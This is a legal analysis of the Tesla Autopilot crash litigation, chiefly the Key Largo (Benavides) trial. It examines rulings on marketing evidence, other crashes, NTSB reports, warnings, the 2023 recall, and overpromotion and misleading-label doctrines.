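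A careful expert would begin with who took part in the survey and what they heard, because Tesla's lawyers would attack both. She would then explain why the comparison with other names matters. If 48 percent of people thought hands-off driving was safe under every name, the fault would lie with the technology or with drivers in general. The gap between the names suggests that the word "Autopilot" is at fault.

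She could not tell the jury that McGee was one of the 48 percent. A survey supports an opinion about ordinary consumers, which is useful in a design-defect claim. In a fraud claim, statistics about other drivers might make one driver's account more believable but could not replace it.

At the Benavides trial, the plaintiffs' human-factors expert, Mary Cummings, mainly compared Tesla's public statements with what the car could do. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Trial* (2025) reported that jurors watched a deposition in which Tesla representative Eloy Rubio Blanco admitted that in 2019 automatic emergency braking would not activate in a T-intersection collision. Cummings told them that Tesla had not disclosed this limit to owners. Asked about Musk's 2016 claim that a Tesla could drive more safely than a human, she said "it wasn't true then and it isn't true now."

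That testimony showed that the car fell short of Tesla's claims, but it did not measure what the public believed. After the verdict, Tesla argued that the only actual consumer evidence came from McGee, who knew that his car would not stop for a stop sign and that he had to watch the road. Judge Bloom found Cummings's evidence sufficient and upheld the verdict. Still, future plaintiffs would be wise to commission a survey. Researchers could describe a road like Card Sound Road to two groups of drivers, call the system "Autopilot" with one group and use a neutral name with the other, and ask both whether the car would brake for an SUV parked beyond the intersection.

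### Who had objected to the name

The plaintiffs' lawyers in Benavides told the jury that Tesla's decision to use the word "Autopilot" at all showed that it was willing to mislead people, Fortune reported. The name alone is weak evidence of that, because a company can choose a misleading name without realising that it misleads anyone. The evidence is much stronger if someone had told Tesla how drivers were likely to understand the name.

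The Mendoza family alleged that Tesla's own employees had objected to the name, but the case settled before the family had to prove it at trial. A family would need emails, meeting notes or testimony from the employees to prove this. The hearsay rule would probably not exclude such evidence, just as it does not exclude Musk's remarks. Tesla would answer that people at companies often argue over names, and that managers who heard an objection and disagreed with it were not lying.

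The Mendoza family also relied on a request from Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority. In October 2016, two and a half years before the Key Largo crash, the agency asked Tesla to stop using the word "Autopilot" in its advertising because it could suggest that drivers need not pay attention. A plaintiff could offer the request to show that Tesla had been warned, whether or not the agency was right.

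Tesla replied to the Germans that the aerospace industry had long used the term for a system that works under a pilot's supervision. The reply proves that Tesla had considered the objection, which helps a plaintiff show that the company knew of the risk. But the reply also helps Tesla defend against a fraud claim, because it suggests that the company believed the name was accurate.

A German competition watchdog, the Wettbewerbszentrale, later sued Tesla over its advertising. In July 2020 a regional court in Munich ruled that phrases including "Autopilot inclusive" misled consumers by suggesting that the car could drive without human intervention. Tesla appealed this first-instance judgment, so it does not by itself establish that German law forbids the name. The ruling would also be of little use in Florida. It came more than a year after the Key Largo crash, so it could not have warned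 Tesla beforehand, and an American judge might well worry that jurors would defer to a foreign court that had applied a different law.

Tesla's decision to give up the name raises the same timing problem. Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal "Autopilot" Crash* (2026) notes that Tesla retired it, and settled a series of other cases, after the Benavides verdict. The change also followed a ruling against Tesla by California's motor-vehicle regulator. Jurors may see the change as an admission of fault. Federal courts do not let plaintiffs use a safety improvement made after an injury to prove that the product was defective or that the company was at fault, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make improvements. The California Supreme Court allowed such evidence in strict-liability cases in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), so a family suing in that state's courts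 over an earlier crash could try to show the jury that Tesla had changed the name.

### The federal warnings that jurors could not see

In 2017 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report on a 2016 crash in Florida that killed Joshua Brown, a Tesla driver. The report identified overreliance on the car's driver-assistance system as a factor, and recommended that Tesla and other carmakers restrict such systems to suitable roads and find better ways to check that drivers were engaged. Singer and Jenness noted that one Board member, Christopher Hart, shared the concern that the name itself would persuade some drivers to stop watching the road.

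A federal official's warning about the same name, for the same reason, nineteen months before the Key Largo crash is close to ideal evidence for a plaintiff. But federal law forbids using any part of an NTSB Board report in a lawsuit for damages resulting from a matter mentioned in the report.

The Benavides plaintiffs argued that the ban covered only lawsuits about the crash the Board had investigated, and that theirs was about a different crash. Judge Bloom disagreed, because the word "matter" in the law could just as easily mean the alleged defect. She also reasoned that Congress wanted the Board to speak freely about safety, and that litigants would have a reason to influence its reports if juries could read them. She applied the ban to the Board's recommendations as well. The plaintiffs could use the factual reports of individual NTSB investigators, which contain what the investigators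 found but not the Board's conclusions.

The ban does not apply to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the agency that regulates car safety and orders recalls. A jury can see its reports if they satisfy the other rules of evidence.

### What Tesla's cars recorded

Tesla had its own evidence that some drivers were ignoring the road, because its cars logged their strikeouts, including McGee's 23 in three months. Such logs help plaintiffs because they record what drivers did, and a company that collects them from many cars can see how common the behaviour is.

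A log shows that the information existed, but not that anyone at Tesla looked at it. To prove that, the plaintiffs would need a report, or an engineer who remembers discussing the data. Strikeouts also have an innocent explanation, since each one records that the car detected an inattentive driver and locked him out. The plaintiffs can respond that if a driver has 23 strikeouts, the earlier lockouts did little to change his behavior, and anyone who reads his log can see that.

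The logs also don't show whether drivers looked away because they trusted the name or for another reason, such as boredom. This evidence therefore supports a claim about weak driver monitoring much better than a claim that Tesla knew its marketing was false. Earlier crashes have the same limitation, though they were by far the most disputed evidence of what Tesla knew.

### Three crashes the jury could hear about

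Evidence of other crashes is dangerous for a defendant, because jurors who hear that more people died may punish the company for those deaths too. Federal courts in Florida therefore require plaintiffs to show three things: 

- the earlier crash was substantially similar to the one on trial,
- it did not happen too long before, and
- its value as proof outweighs any prejudice or confusion.

How similar another crash must be to the one at issue depends on whether the plaintiffs want to use it to prove that the defect existed, or only that the company had notice, meaning that it knew or should have known of the danger.

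Judge Bloom first asked the plaintiffs for details of each crash, including the model and year of the car, the date, the type of collision and how its Autopilot differed from McGee's. On July 13, 2025, the day before the trial began, she admitted three crashes, as she explained in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Order on Admissibility of Other Accidents* (2025):

- Brown's crash in Florida in 2016, in which his Model S hit the side of a tractor-trailer. The plaintiffs called McGee "just another Josh Brown".
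- A crash in Kanagawa, Japan. A Model X was following a slower vehicle, which moved aside to avoid an obstruction. The Tesla sped up to its set speed and, according to the plaintiffs, failed to detect a stationary vehicle, a motorcycle and pedestrians.
- The Banner crash in Florida in March 2019. The driver switched on Autopilot about ten seconds before his Model 3 went under a semi-truck crossing the highway at 68 mph, shearing off the car's roof.

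Tesla objected that none of the three drivers had been pressing the accelerator, reaching for a dropped object or holding the wheel, and that none had hit a vehicle standing sideways beside the road. Judge Bloom answered that the test does not require identical circumstances. One driver had been watching a movie, one was asleep, and one was distracted for an unknown reason. All three had become distracted despite Tesla's monitoring, which tended to show that Tesla knew before McGee's crash that the monitoring did not keep drivers engaged. Tesla could use the differences to argue that the crashes proved little.

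Her reasoning works well for driver monitoring, but less well for the claim that the car should have braked, because McGee, unlike the other drivers, had his foot on the accelerator. Judge Bloom acknowledged that this might limit how the plaintiffs could use the crashes, but said they had alleged other defects that did not depend on the brakes.

### The other 229

The plaintiffs also wanted the jury to hear about 229 other incidents. Of these, 211 came from a NHTSA report and were frontal crashes in which a car on Autopilot hit something or someone in its path. Tesla had mentioned the other 18 in its answers to requests for admission, in which one side asks the other during discovery to accept particular facts as true.

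At first Judge Bloom excluded evidence of all 229 crashes. The plaintiffs had not told her the models and years of the cars or which crashes happened before McGee's, so she could not compare them with his.

The judge partly changed her mind on July 20, during the trial, in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Reconsideration* (2025). She let the jury see Tesla's answers about the 18 accidents because the federal rules treat facts a party has admitted as conclusively established. The plaintiffs could not discuss the accidents in any more detail because they still had not shown that the accidents were similar.

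The judge admitted the crashes in the NHTSA report that happened before April 25, 2019, but only to show that Tesla had notice. She accepted that the similarity test is looser when plaintiffs offer crashes for that purpose. According to the plaintiffs, each of these crashes involved an inattentive driver on Autopilot who hit an object directly in the car's path. She also relied on a defect report that Tesla sent NHTSA in 2023, which described driver inattention as a problem for every model with any version of Autopilot. That report came too late to prove what Tesla knew in 2019, but it helped to show that the older crashes involved the same problem.

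Judge Bloom added that notice could matter even if Tesla received it after McGee bought his car. Tesla can change its cars' software remotely, so it might have improved the driver monitoring at almost any time before the crash. A maker of ordinary machinery would have a much better argument that it learned of the danger too late.

Tesla challenged these rulings in its post-trial motion. It counted eight accidents in its answers, where the judge had counted 18, and argued that an admission proves that an accident happened but not that it is relevant. Tesla seems to be right about relevance, because the similarity test exists to keep out crashes that might mislead a jury, and Judge Bloom had found that these crashes did not pass it. However, the harm may have been small because the plaintiffs could not describe the crashes.

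Whether Judge Bloom was right to use the relaxed test is a closer question. Tesla argued that the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court above her, had never adopted it, and that some of the decisions she cited were about what a party must hand over in discovery, where the standard is lower. Tesla also objected that the plaintiffs' description was so general that it left out how each collision happened. But the Eleventh Circuit has written that the similarity test leaves "some play in the joints" depending on how a party wants to use the evidence. Judge Bloom could reasonably conclude that it takes less similarity to show that earlier crashes warned a company than to prove a defect. California law favors the plaintiffs more clearly. In *Laird v. T. W. Mather* (1958), its Supreme Court said that an earlier accident offered to show notice need only have been enough to draw the defendant's attention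 to the danger.

Judge Bloom told the jury to consider the earlier crashes only as evidence that Tesla knew about them, and not to infer that a defect had caused them or that their circumstances were similar to McGee's. Tesla argued that the plaintiffs had still urged jurors to punish it for ignoring a string of similar accidents. That objection has some force, because knowing about the earlier crashes would have alerted Tesla to a problem only if they had something in common with McGee's.

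### The comparison with aircraft

Tesla's defence of the name starts with the comparison to an aircraft's autopilot, which holds a course and an altitude while the pilots remain responsible for the flight, and which can't safely do everything they do. In that sense, "Autopilot" describes a Level 2 system quite accurately. Many people already know the word, so a carmaker can fairly call it familiar shorthand for a system that helps a responsible driver.

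The comparison has two weaknesses. First, airline pilots train for years and practise taking over when the automation fails, and at cruising altitude they usually have more time to react than a driver approaching a stop sign. Second, the law looks at how ordinary drivers understand the word. If many of them think that an aircraft's autopilot flies the plane while the crew relaxes, a technically accurate comparison will still mislead them. The IIHS survey suggests that a good number of people do understand the name in something like that way.

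Tesla also argues that no driver relies on a name alone. When IIHS published its survey, Tesla joked that the institute must also object to the word "automobile", and said that it gave owners clear guidance before and while they used Autopilot. IIHS had surveyed drivers in general, few of whom had used such a system. Teoh acknowledged that drivers cannot learn to use a system from its name alone, but he still thought that carmakers should avoid misleading names.

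Experience with the car might also correct a false impression. Singer and Jenness described an earlier study by Beggiato and Krems in which 51 people read accurate, incomplete or incorrect descriptions of an adaptive cruise control system and then used it in a driving simulator over six weeks. Their beliefs about the system gradually became more accurate. If McGee's beliefs about Autopilot did too, he should have learned what it could not do during his three months of commuting.

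But drivers learn only about the limits they run into. In a follow-up study on real roads, 15 people drove the same route ten times over two months and tended to forget limitations they had heard about in training but never experienced. In the AAA Foundation experiment, an uneventful drive made people more confident, sometimes about situations the system could not handle. The gap between the two groups' expectations about collisions narrowed only because the DriveAssist group became more trusting. McGee may never have approached a parked SUV at a T-intersection with Autopilot on before that night, so his earlier drives may have given him no reason to doubt that the car would stop for one.

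The argument from aviation is even weaker for Full Self-Driving, because no aircraft system has that name. Smith (2025), in *"Self-Driving" Means Self-Driving*, documents a broad consensus among developers and regulators that the term correctly describes only a system whose user does not need to pay attention. He says Tesla has used it that way too. If a plaintiff can prove this with Tesla's own documents, the company will find it hard to argue that it understood the term differently when it sold the software to drivers.

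## What do owner's manuals and on-screen warnings prove?

Tesla's main answer to the marketing argument is that it told drivers what Autopilot could not do. The owner of a 2019 Model S got these warnings through the owner's manual, an agreement before he first used Autosteer, a message each time he switched it on, alerts while he drove, and a lockout if he kept ignoring the alerts. In the Key Largo case, Tesla used the warnings to show that McGee knew he had to watch the road, while the plaintiffs used them to show that Tesla knew where Autosteer was unsafe and let him use it there anyway.

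### What Tesla told drivers, and when

The manual had the most detail, but drivers saw it only if they opened it on the touchscreen. In her summary-judgment order for the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, Judge Bloom set out sixteen passages from it. Tesla wrote that the cruise control "is not a collision warning or avoidance system" and that above 50 mph it might not brake for an object only partly in the lane. Tesla also told owners never to depend on automatic emergency braking to avoid a collision. It described Autosteer as "intended for use only on highways and limited-access roads", and not for places where there might be cyclists or pedestrians. Many of the passages mentioned serious injury or death.

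To use Autosteer for the first time, the driver had to park, turn the feature on from the touchscreen and accept an agreement. *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner*, a Florida appeal-court opinion (Kuntz, 2025), quotes the agreement for the Model 3 in which Jeremy Banner died under a semi-truck in March 2019. Tesla told drivers that Autosteer "does not make your vehicle autonomous" and that it had designed the feature for highways with a centre divider and "no cross-traffic". Tesla also called Autosteer a "Beta", meaning software still in testing, but explained that it used the word to encourage vigilance and would not have used it for a phone or computer. A driver could therefore conclude either that Autosteer was unfinished or that Tesla was being modest about it.

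After that, each time the driver switched on Autosteer, the car displayed a message to keep his hands on the wheel and "be prepared to take over at any time". If the car did not detect his hands while Autosteer was running, it showed a reminder, then a large red image with a loud, escalating chime. Three warnings led to a lockout, or strikeout. When he had been pressing the accelerator for six seconds, the car displayed a separate alert that the cruise control would not brake.

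### Was the danger obvious?

Tesla could avoid a duty to warn by showing either that the danger would have been obvious to a reasonable person or that McGee already knew about it. In *Grieco v. Daiho Sangyo* (2022), a driver inhaled a dust-removing spray to get high and crashed into someone else. A Florida appeal court held that the danger of doing this was obvious, so the sellers had no duty to warn about it.

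Tesla wanted Judge Bloom to treat the Key Largo crash in the same way. Its post-trial motion described the danger as McGee's own recklessness in running a stop sign at speed, at night, while searching for his phone, a risk nobody needs a manual to understand. Judge Bloom had described the danger as relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision. Tesla's description is a fair account of what McGee did wrong, but it leaves out the product. A product warning should tell people about the thing they are using, and learning to drive does not teach anyone when a Tesla will brake. *Grieco* is also a weak comparison because nobody had advertised the dust spray as a way to drive more safely.

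Judge Bloom supported her view with Musk's safety claims and a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, in which 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself. The survey adds little support, because the other 93 percent did not.

McGee's own knowledge was a closer question. According to Tesla's motion, he had driven Card Sound Road dozens of times, and he agreed that the car had always stopped at that stop sign because he pressed the brake. The road ends there, so Tesla could argue that he knew not to look away as he approached. The plaintiffs could answer that he had lost track of where he was, because he told the emergency operator that he "ended up missing the turn". Judge Bloom left the question to the jury, which might see McGee as a driver who was in charge of the car but trusted the software to assist him.

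### Why the messages on the screen did not end the case

Tesla also argued that its warnings were adequate as a matter of law, meaning so clear that no reasonable jury could fault them. Judge Bloom rejected this argument for the on-screen messages, which she considered "more akin to instructions than warnings". Florida courts expect a warning to mention the harm that could result from ignoring it, such as serious injury or death. The messages in McGee's car told him to pay attention and be ready to take over, but not what might happen if he didn't.

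Tesla replied after the trial that the plaintiffs were asking for a warning to follow its warnings. Every driver knows that ignoring the road can kill someone, so this is a good answer to the complaint that the messages did not mention death. It is less convincing against the complaint that they covered the driver's job but not the car's limits. A driver who reads "Be prepared to take over" does not learn that the car might detect a parked SUV and carry on towards it at 62 mph without sounding an alert. Tesla put its most serious warnings in the manual, which drivers could ignore, and only its mildest on the screen they had to look at.

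Tesla also relied on the alerts McGee received that night. It said he got one audible alert to put his hands on the wheel and four visual warnings in the 75 seconds before impact. But the times in Judge Bloom's order make these alerts weaker evidence. The alert that the cruise control would not brake came about 66 seconds before the crash, and the car gave him no other alert until Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before impact. If both accounts are right, most of the alerts came within a span of about nine seconds, roughly a mile before the intersection.

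In Florida, a person who ignores a warning usually cannot blame its wording for his injury. Tesla argued that McGee had ignored a warning. Yet he may have obeyed the audible alert, because Tesla also said that the car detected his hands on the wheel for the final 20 seconds. The sensor registered his hands even though he was looking for his phone, which the plaintiffs considered the main flaw in Tesla's driver monitoring.

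### The manual McGee never read

McGee testified that he knew the car had a manual and had never looked at it. Under the rule from *Lopez v. Southern Coatings*, that would normally have ended any claim about its wording. Judge Bloom accepted the rule but considered an exception for cases in which the company's own choices explain why the user did not read the warning. She relied on three earlier decisions:

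- In *Brown v. Glade & Grove Supply* (1994), a Florida appeal court held that the location of a warning, or the way a company conveys it, can make the warning defective even if the wording is good.
- In *Stanley Industries v. W.M. Barr* (1992), a fire broke out after two Spanish-speaking workers used linseed oil with an English-only warning label. The oil's maker and seller had advertised in Miami's Spanish-language media. A federal judge thought a court had to ask why a user had not read a warning before holding it against him.
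- In *Thomas v. Bombardier* (2010), a company sold a vehicle for two riders but put the warning where only the driver could easily see it. The judge would not dismiss the passenger's claim.

The plaintiffs' expert Mary Cummings testified that the warnings in Tesla's electronic manual were difficult to reach, and that Tesla had no way to ensure drivers got the information. She also said that McGee had not known he could open the manual in the car. Judge Bloom therefore left the placement of the warnings to the jury. Stempel (2025), in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*, reported that the claim survived partly because the risks might be hard to find in the touchscreen manual. Bloom did not find that the manual was hard to use. She thought its warnings appeared accurate, clear and unambiguous, but chose not to decide whether their content was adequate.

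Tesla's strong reply was that drivers could open the manual by touching the screen, and that McGee had testified he never read the paper manuals for his other cars. If that testimony is true, the electronic format probably made no difference. Easy access to the manual also makes the case unlike *Thomas*, in which the passenger could not easily have seen the warning. The plaintiffs pointed to McGee's testimony that he would probably have expected the car to stop even after reading the manual. That supports their view that the manual was unclear, but it also suggests that a manual he could find more easily would not have prevented the crash.

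The plaintiffs' better arguments did not depend on the manual. They said that Tesla had not adequately explained that Autopilot was still in beta, and that the alerts did not keep drivers attentive. McGee had to accept the agreement before using Autosteer, and he heard the chimes regularly. Cummings conceded, though, that she had no scientific study showing that the beta label confused anyone.

A weak theory about the manual could still matter on appeal. Tesla argued that the court had to order a new trial if even one of the plaintiffs' theories lacked support in the evidence, because the verdict did not reveal which theories the jury had accepted. Judge Bloom denied the request.

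The California Supreme Court has been less willing to excuse a user who did not read a label. In *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), a mother who read only Spanish gave her baby aspirin without asking anyone to translate the English warnings. The court rejected the family's claims even though the company had advertised the aspirin in Spanish. It relied heavily on the fact that regulators required the warnings only in English, so a case about a car's touchscreen might turn out differently.

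### How the plaintiffs used Tesla's warnings against it

A warning shows that the company knew about a danger. Tesla had told its customers that Autosteer was for roads with a centre divider and was unlikely to work as intended on hills, on sharp curves or near toll booths. Alan Moore, the plaintiffs' engineering expert, compared these statements with Card Sound Road, where McGee crashed. The road has no centre divider, climbs over bridges, and has sharp curves, a toll booth, cyclists, pedestrians and cross traffic.

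The car's navigation system could identify the class of road, and the car had limited cruise control to 45 mph because it was not on a highway. Tesla already prevented drivers from using Autosteer or cruise control in some circumstances, such as with a door open, a seatbelt unfastened or the headlights off. The plaintiffs could therefore ask why Tesla had written a rule about roads in the manual when it could have programmed the rule into the car.

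Tesla answered that SAE's guidance left the choice of road to the driver of a Level 2 car, and that blocking Autosteer on Card Sound Road would not have prevented the crash. McGee knew the road and still chose to speed and look away. Moore conceded that he would be "reaching" into hypotheticals if he guessed what McGee would have done without Autosteer. Judge Bloom thought Moore's opinion was reliable enough for the jury because a driver who has to steer is likely to pay more attention. That inference is plausible, but it is about drivers in general, not McGee in particular.

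McGee's 23 strikeouts can be read as proof that Tesla repeatedly told him he was not paying attention. Each strikeout followed three warnings, so he received about 69 warnings in three months from those episodes alone. But the strikeouts can equally be read as proof that the warnings had little effect. The vehicle data showed that he got about one strikeout on every commute, regained Autopilot after an average of two and a half minutes, and used it for between 84 and 91 percent of his driving time. The chimes had probably become a routine interruption to him rather than a sign of danger.

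Moore argued that his proposed week-long suspension would probably have prevented the crash, either because McGee would have paid more attention to avoid losing a feature he used constantly, or because he would have lost it and probably been driving without it that night. Tesla objected that week-long suspensions would have changed when the earlier strikeouts happened, so nobody could know whether McGee would have been suspended on the day of the crash. Judge Bloom called this argument persuasive but left the jury to decide how much it weakened Moore's opinion. Moore's evidence that suspensions change behaviour was weaker, since it came from undocumented conversations with Tesla owners.

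### Can a warning cure a defective design?

A warning leaves the danger in place and relies on the user to avoid it, while a safer design removes the danger or makes the mistake harder to make. Tesla could warn drivers not to use Autosteer on rural roads, or it could make Autosteer unavailable there. Some warnings are unavoidable because no engineer can stop a driver from looking at the scenery, but a car with a map can detect that it is on a rural road and keep Autosteer off.

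Tesla can find support in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, whose section on defective products Florida's courts follow. Under an official comment on that section, a seller who gives a warning may assume that people will read and obey it, and a product that is safe when they do is not defective. Autopilot might well have been safe enough with an attentive driver on a divided highway.

The later Restatement (Third) takes nearly the opposite view. If a company can reasonably design a risk out of a product, it cannot rely instead on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. The Texas Supreme Court adopted this approach in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic put a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim, although a label on the tyre warned him never to do this. The tyre exploded and injured him. He argued that the company could have designed the edge of the tyre not to break,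 and did not complain about the warning. The court upheld a verdict in his favour.

That case does not bind a judge in Florida, where the Supreme Court in *Aubin* declined to adopt the Third Restatement's test for defective designs. Its reasoning still fits driver-assistance software unusually well, because Tesla's cars record every strikeout, whereas a tyre company does not find out when a mechanic ignores its label. A company with that data has less reason to assume that drivers obey its warnings.

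Judge Bloom did not have to choose between the two Restatements. She treated design defect and failure to warn as separate claims, and she did not accept that the driver's responsibility for the car settled whether its design was safe. In her view, using Autopilot where it was not designed to work could still be more dangerous, especially for a driver who did not fully understand the risks. The warnings can still help Tesla on the design claim, because jurors can consider them when deciding what an ordinary consumer would expect and how likely drivers were to misuse the car. That does not settle how jurors should weigh a warning against an advertisement that suggests the opposite.

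The appeal court in Banner's case gave Tesla's warnings more weight. Kuntz wrote that Tesla had "repeatedly warned against misuse of the features", and that this was standard industry practice. After the Benavides trial, Tesla cited the opinion to argue that its warnings were adequate. But the judges in Banner's case were deciding whether his family could seek punitive damages, which require much worse conduct than selling a product with a poor warning. A company's warnings can be good enough to avoid punitive damages even if it chose an unsafe design.

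### What the 2023 recall can prove

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after NHTSA investigated Autopilot and concluded that its controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. NHTSA found that the system supervised drivers too weakly for how much of the driving it did. Tesla updated the cars' software to alert drivers more often, among other changes, but did not restrict Autosteer to the roads it was designed for. Tesla has also introduced a one-week suspension like the one Moore proposed.

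Cummings thought the changes would probably have prevented the Key Largo crash, because McGee would probably have been under suspension that day. But a federal rule bars plaintiffs from using later safety improvements to prove fault, a defect or the need for a warning. They can use an improvement for other purposes, such as showing that it was feasible if the company disputes this.

Judge Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida applied this distinction to the recall in her *Omnibus Order on Parties' Motions in Limine*, which ruled on what evidence the jury could hear. The plaintiffs could use the recall to show that better monitoring was feasible, because Tesla had defended Autopilot as state of the art. She noted that this was largely moot, since Tesla did not dispute that it could have made the change. A carmaker that concedes feasibility has a good argument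 for keeping a recall out of evidence.

The recall is fairly good evidence that similar software was feasible before April 2019, because Tesla updated cars already on the road without replacing any parts. It does not help the plaintiffs prove that Tesla should have used a cabin camera, because a software update cannot add one. The recall and the defect report that Tesla sent NHTSA in 2023 also came too late to prove what Tesla knew before the crash.

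Judges have more freedom than juries to consider a later improvement. When Tesla argued that there was no evidence that a week-long suspension would change how people drove, Judge Bloom answered that Tesla had undermined this argument by adopting one itself. She was deciding whether Moore's opinion was reliable enough for the jury to hear, not whether Tesla was at fault. If a Tesla witness told jurors that suspensions do not work, the plaintiffs could also use Tesla's adoption of suspensions to challenge that witness.

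NHTSA later opened another investigation into whether the recall's update was adequate, and told Tesla about 20 crashes in cars that had already received it. Those crashes support the plaintiffs' view that alerts alone are a poor substitute for limiting where Autosteer works. But they also weaken Cummings's opinion that the recall's changes would probably have saved Benavides Leon.

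## When a warning contradicts the marketing, which one counts?

Tesla told drivers in writing that Autosteer did not make a car autonomous, but sold it as part of Autopilot, a name that suggested the car could drive itself. Under the Restatement comment that Florida courts follow, a seller who gives a warning may assume that people will obey it. That assumption is harder to defend if the seller has also given people a reason to take the warning lightly. American courts dealt with this conflict long before driver-assistance software existed, in lawsuits over prescription drugs that injured people and packaging that misled shoppers.

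### Promotion that cancels a warning

The drug company Parke-Davis sold Chloromycetin, an antibiotic that could save a typhoid patient's life. By 1952 doctors had linked it to aplastic anaemia, a rare and often fatal failure of the bone marrow. The Food and Drug Administration required a warning, and the company complied, telling doctors not to use the drug for minor infections and to order blood tests during prolonged treatment. It also wrote to 200,000 physicians. By one estimate, it publicised the warning between 85 and 90 million times.

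In 1958 Dr John Wolf prescribed Chloromycetin to Carney Love for a sore gum and again for bronchitis, with several refills and no blood tests. She developed aplastic anaemia. Wolf had known of the danger from the company's warnings, from medical school and from research during his internship.

Parke-Davis argued that it could not be liable, because it had given the warning and the doctor knew what it meant. In the California Court of Appeal's *Love v. Wolf* (1964), the judges disagreed. They thought a jury could find the company liable by the following route:

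1. The company's promotion undermined its own warning. Its salesmen assured doctors that there was no valid scientific proof that the drug caused the anaemia, and that the government had cleared it with no limit on the range of diseases.
2. The promotion influenced this doctor. Wolf testified that in 1958 the salesmen had presented the drug as less dangerous than it had seemed in 1952, and that he had partly relied on them.
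3. He prescribed it for a kind of infection for which the company had recommended it.
4. The promotion had therefore "withdrawn or cancelled" the warning, and the company shared responsibility with the doctor.

Wolf's own carelessness would have been the only legal cause if the promotion had not led him to prescribe the drug, however irresponsible the salesmen were. But Love did not have to show that anyone had lied. The judges accepted that the company's officers seemed to believe in the drug, and that some of the salesmen's claims may have been literally true.

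The judges still overturned Love's $334,046 judgment because they counted 60 instances of flagrant misconduct by her lawyer. He had called Parke-Davis a "con outfit" and based arguments on profits that nobody had proved. The judges wrote that sales figures could help show why a company might promote a drug too hard, but that a lawyer could not use them to argue that the company could afford to pay. At the retrial, according to a later California Court of Appeal opinion, Love won $180,000 from Parke-Davis and the jury cleared Wolf. The trial judge then ordered another trial of the claim against Wolf and of the amount Parke-Davis owed.

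The California Supreme Court adopted the doctrine in *Stevens v. Parke, Davis* (1973), a wrongful-death case about the same drug. Parke-Davis had run full-page advertisements in medical journals that did not mention side effects, and the 1962 edition of a drug encyclopedia that many doctors used carried no warning about the drug. The court upheld the company's liability and said jurors could infer from the scale of the promotion that it had influenced the doctor who treated Phyllis Stevens.

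### Does the doctrine fit Autopilot?

In a car crash, the driver is in the doctor's position and the victim is in the patient's. Love had probably never read the warnings or met a salesman, but that did not defeat her claim, because the company had to warn her doctor. A bystander like Naibel Benavides Leon was in much the same position. The doctrine also concerns carelessness, so a family doesn't have to prove that Tesla meant to deceive anyone.

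Tesla's closest parallel to the salesmen's talk is the opening message of its 2016 video, which said the person in the driver's seat was only there for legal reasons. Unlike ordinary praise for a product, this message implied that the rule requiring a driver was a formality. Musk's prediction that human intervention would soon make driving less safe had a similar effect. A driver who believed either claim might well take the chime to hold the wheel as a legal precaution.

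The second step, showing that the marketing influenced the driver, is the difficult one in the Key Largo case. Wolf admitted that the salesmen had influenced him, but the plaintiffs had much weaker evidence of that kind about George McGee. Jurors can infer influence from a large campaign, as in *Stevens*, but that inference would be more useful to a family whose driver died, as Genesis Mendoza did. Judge Chhabria demanded proof of reliance on each statement for fraud, whereas a family arguing overpromotion would use the campaign only to explain why the driver disregarded a warning.

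Tesla could also point to the order of events. The salesmen visited Wolf years after the 1952 warnings, and he recalled no literature against wider use of the drug from 1955 to 1957. A Tesla repeats its warning every time the driver switches on Autosteer, so an advertisement the driver saw months earlier can hardly have cancelled it. McGee's strikeouts suggest that repeating the warning did little, but they are poor evidence that advertising was the reason.

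The third step is also a problem because Tesla never recommended Autosteer for roads like Card Sound Road, let alone for a driver searching the floor for his phone. Mendoza was on a highway, where Tesla did intend people to use it. The doctrine would therefore have helped his family more than the Key Largo plaintiffs, even though the Key Largo plaintiffs are the ones who won at trial. Both drug decisions also come from California and concern prescriptions, so no judge in either state has to apply them to a car.

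### Fine print under a misleading headline

California's consumer statutes use a different test, which is whether an advertisement would probably deceive a reasonable consumer. A significant share of the public, or of the company's target customers, must be likely to misunderstand it while acting reasonably, so misreadings by a few careless people are not enough. In *In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation*, Judge Lin applied this test to the Tesla buyers' claims, taking it from *Williams v. Gerber Products* (2008), a Ninth Circuit decision about snacks for toddlers.

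Gerber's Fruit Juice Snacks had pictures of oranges, peaches, strawberries and cherries on the package, but the only juice in them was white grape juice from concentrate. Parents could have learned this from the ingredient list on the side, along with the fact that the snacks were mainly corn syrup and sugar. The trial judge dismissed the parents' lawsuit, but the Ninth Circuit revived it. The judges thought reasonable shoppers expect an ingredient list to confirm the claims on the front of the box, so Gerber could not mislead people on the front and rely on the small print to correct them.

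The rule is different if the headline could mean more than one thing. In *McGinity v. Procter & Gamble* (2023), a shopper complained that "Nature Fusion" shampoo contained synthetic ingredients. The Ninth Circuit thought the phrase could mean either a wholly natural product or a mixture of natural and synthetic ingredients. Shoppers could check the back label to find out which, so the lawsuit failed.

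*Whiteside v. Kimberly Clark* (2024) shows how much the position of a disclaimer can matter. The company sold baby wipes as "plant-based", although they contained synthetic ingredients. Some packages had an asterisk after the phrase and a note on the front that read, in substance, at least 70 percent plant material by weight. The Ninth Circuit let the claims over the packages without asterisks continue and rejected the rest, because shoppers who see an asterisk know there is a qualification to read.

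"Autopilot" is closer to the shampoo label than to the snack label, because it could mean a system that replaces the driver or one that assists the driver. A sentence on the same web page telling buyers to supervise the car could clarify which. Tesla could also cite *Moore v. Trader Joe's* (2021), in which the Ninth Circuit expected buyers of a specialty honey to take more care than ordinary grocery shoppers. Someone spending tens of thousands of dollars on a car should read at least as carefully as those buyers.

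A plaintiff would reply that a word is ambiguous in this sense only if it prompts a reasonable person to check. The IIHS survey suggests that many people would see no reason to check. A plaintiff could challenge "Full Self-Driving" much more easily, because the ordinary meaning of the words contradicts any warning that the driver must supervise.

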